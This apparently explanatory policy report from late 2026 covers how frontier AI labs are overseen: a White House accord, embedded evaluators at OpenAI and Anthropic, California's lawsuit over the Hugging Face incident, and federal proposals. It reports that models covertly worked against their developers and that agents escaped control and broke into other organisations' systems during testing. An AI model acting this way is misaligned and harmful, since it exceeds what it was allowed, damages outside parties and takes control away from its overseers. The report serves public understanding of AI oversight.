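Export controls are therefore much more powerful than a voluntary review. They took two flagship models off the market within hours and kept them off for nearly three weeks. But they are poorly suited to dealing with unfinished tests. The government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, and a rule based on nationality makes little sense when an American criminal could exploit the same fault just as easily. A lab also can't plan for such an order or know in advance what evidence would satisfy the department.

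### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding.

The accord has four layers. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

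The accord would fill some large gaps if every company followed it well. It asks both xAI and Meta for board oversight, whereas xAI's framework doesn't set out who approves a launch and Meta's gives its directors no role. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord specifies no single method of testing and no common auditor appointed by the government, so a company could meet its commitment with either a thorough investigation or a short review of documents. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

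The accord also has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A lab that launched a model before its auditor had finished would break no law, and the public might not learn of it.

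Some regulators have more control over the labs' customers than over the labs. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Such defences limit the damage a badly tested model could do, but the lab still decides when to release it.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab, with access to its models, records and staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and giving them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

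On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information |
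| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI has promised public reporting in general terms |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, although the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are better than the ones METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI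 refused to confirm something, so readers may at least know that information is missing.

The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

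Goodfire may not be fully independent of OpenAI, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but evaluators generally have less reason to criticise a company that might buy them.

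None of the four assessments has to finish before OpenAI releases a model. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the agreements. The assessments concentrate on training and internal use, which is a reasonable place to start because OpenAI's worst incidents occurred there. A further Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, is the most closely linked to launch decisions. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results inform releases.

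Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. An ordinary employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues over months or years, while the evaluators have short contracts, no access to the company's Slack and limits on whom they can talk to. thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check would be the most useful one for judging a release, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the company met an unpublished standard, such as the one GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

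Three safety researchers made similar complaints soon after OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The three may resent their dismissal, but they know how OpenAI handles requests for access. If employees think they could lose their jobs for telling an evaluator too much, the formal terms of access will matter less.

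OpenAI has some good reasons for these limits. An evaluator with an employee's access could leak customers' data or the company's research, and the limits also give each evaluator a clear task. The company has described these assessments as a first phase. Whether it has kept its pledge depends largely on what follows the pilots, because a six-week project can't replace a permanent evaluator.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

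Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. KTVU reports that METR, under contract to Anthropic, has reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how quickly its models are improving.

METR had this kind of access for an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The evaluators used a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

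A review like this examines the lab's reasoning as well as its test scores. But it covers a report Anthropic publishes on a fixed schedule, so it may not coincide with a launch. The reviewers who assessed Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological rating wanted the same kind of independent judgement for individual models.

Outside testing can also create risks. Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into other organisations during evaluations, and an outside company, Irregular, was running the test in Meta's case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cyber evaluators use models with reduced safeguards and run thousands of tests that reward models for persisting and getting around obstacles. Anthropic now sets conditions for partners that run these tests in their own environments. A law that required more outside testing would therefore also need rules for how testers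 contain the models.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

A lab can also be sued after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI signed with its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the Hugging Face incident and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

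California relies on two general laws that long predate frontier AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored, and that it allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation.

The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Traditional examples include pollution and blocked roads. California claims that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could reply that dangerous-capability tests have high social value because without them nobody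 would know which safeguards a model needs.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users. The order may matter more than the money, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests.

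California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's complaint alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Not all of the incidents are confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

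OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the detailed reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI is right that other labs have had similar incidents, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their models. But those incidents don't rebut the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

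The complaint is mainly about development and testing, and it distinguishes OpenAI's released models, which have safeguards, from experimental models, whose safeguards the company removes. But the claim about misleading statements could also apply to a launch. If a lab released a model with a system card that exaggerated its testing, a state could argue that the lab had deceived customers. This gives labs a reason to make their safety claims accurate, but also to keep them vague. Laws such as SB 53 reduce that vagueness by requiring some disclosure.

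Other states have sued over a product already in public use. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence and strict liability, which can make a company responsible for a dangerous product even if the company was careful. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press counts at least eight states with suits over harm to children or dangerous advice.

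Liability can make a lab pay for more of the harm it causes, which could have led the firm in the invented example to wait. But courts are slow, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its value. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the model before they can sue. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

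On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks when they release a frontier model and also when they start to train it or use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
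- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- A lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached certain capability levels would have to meet matching safety standards, and the authorities could block training or deployment if they didn't.

The second and fifth principles would give US authorities the power, which they now lack, to stop a release because of test results. How much this would help when tests are unfinished depends on who bears the burden of proof. A lab with inconclusive results could launch if the authorities had to show that the model is dangerous, but not if the lab had to show that it had met the standard.

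A lab could still sell the model during the waiting period, but people would have time to study it before it helped build a successor. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be about as long as the recent gap between OpenAI's flagship releases. Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days after training ends, during which it will still use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe.

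InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under his proposal, companies would also remain liable for carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Without that liability, a lab in a case like California's could argue that a completed checklist protected it.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could change as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful labs from falling behind, and complains that it now makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals have comparable rules.

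The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It would also base the thresholds largely on perplexity. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code. A regulator would need a test it could run itself. Amodei's outline also leaves many details open, but it at least gives an authority the power to say no.

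Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would avoid arguments about whether a particular set of tests was complete, but someone would still need tests to decide which models were too powerful.

Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The Democrats could then pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and might not sign it.
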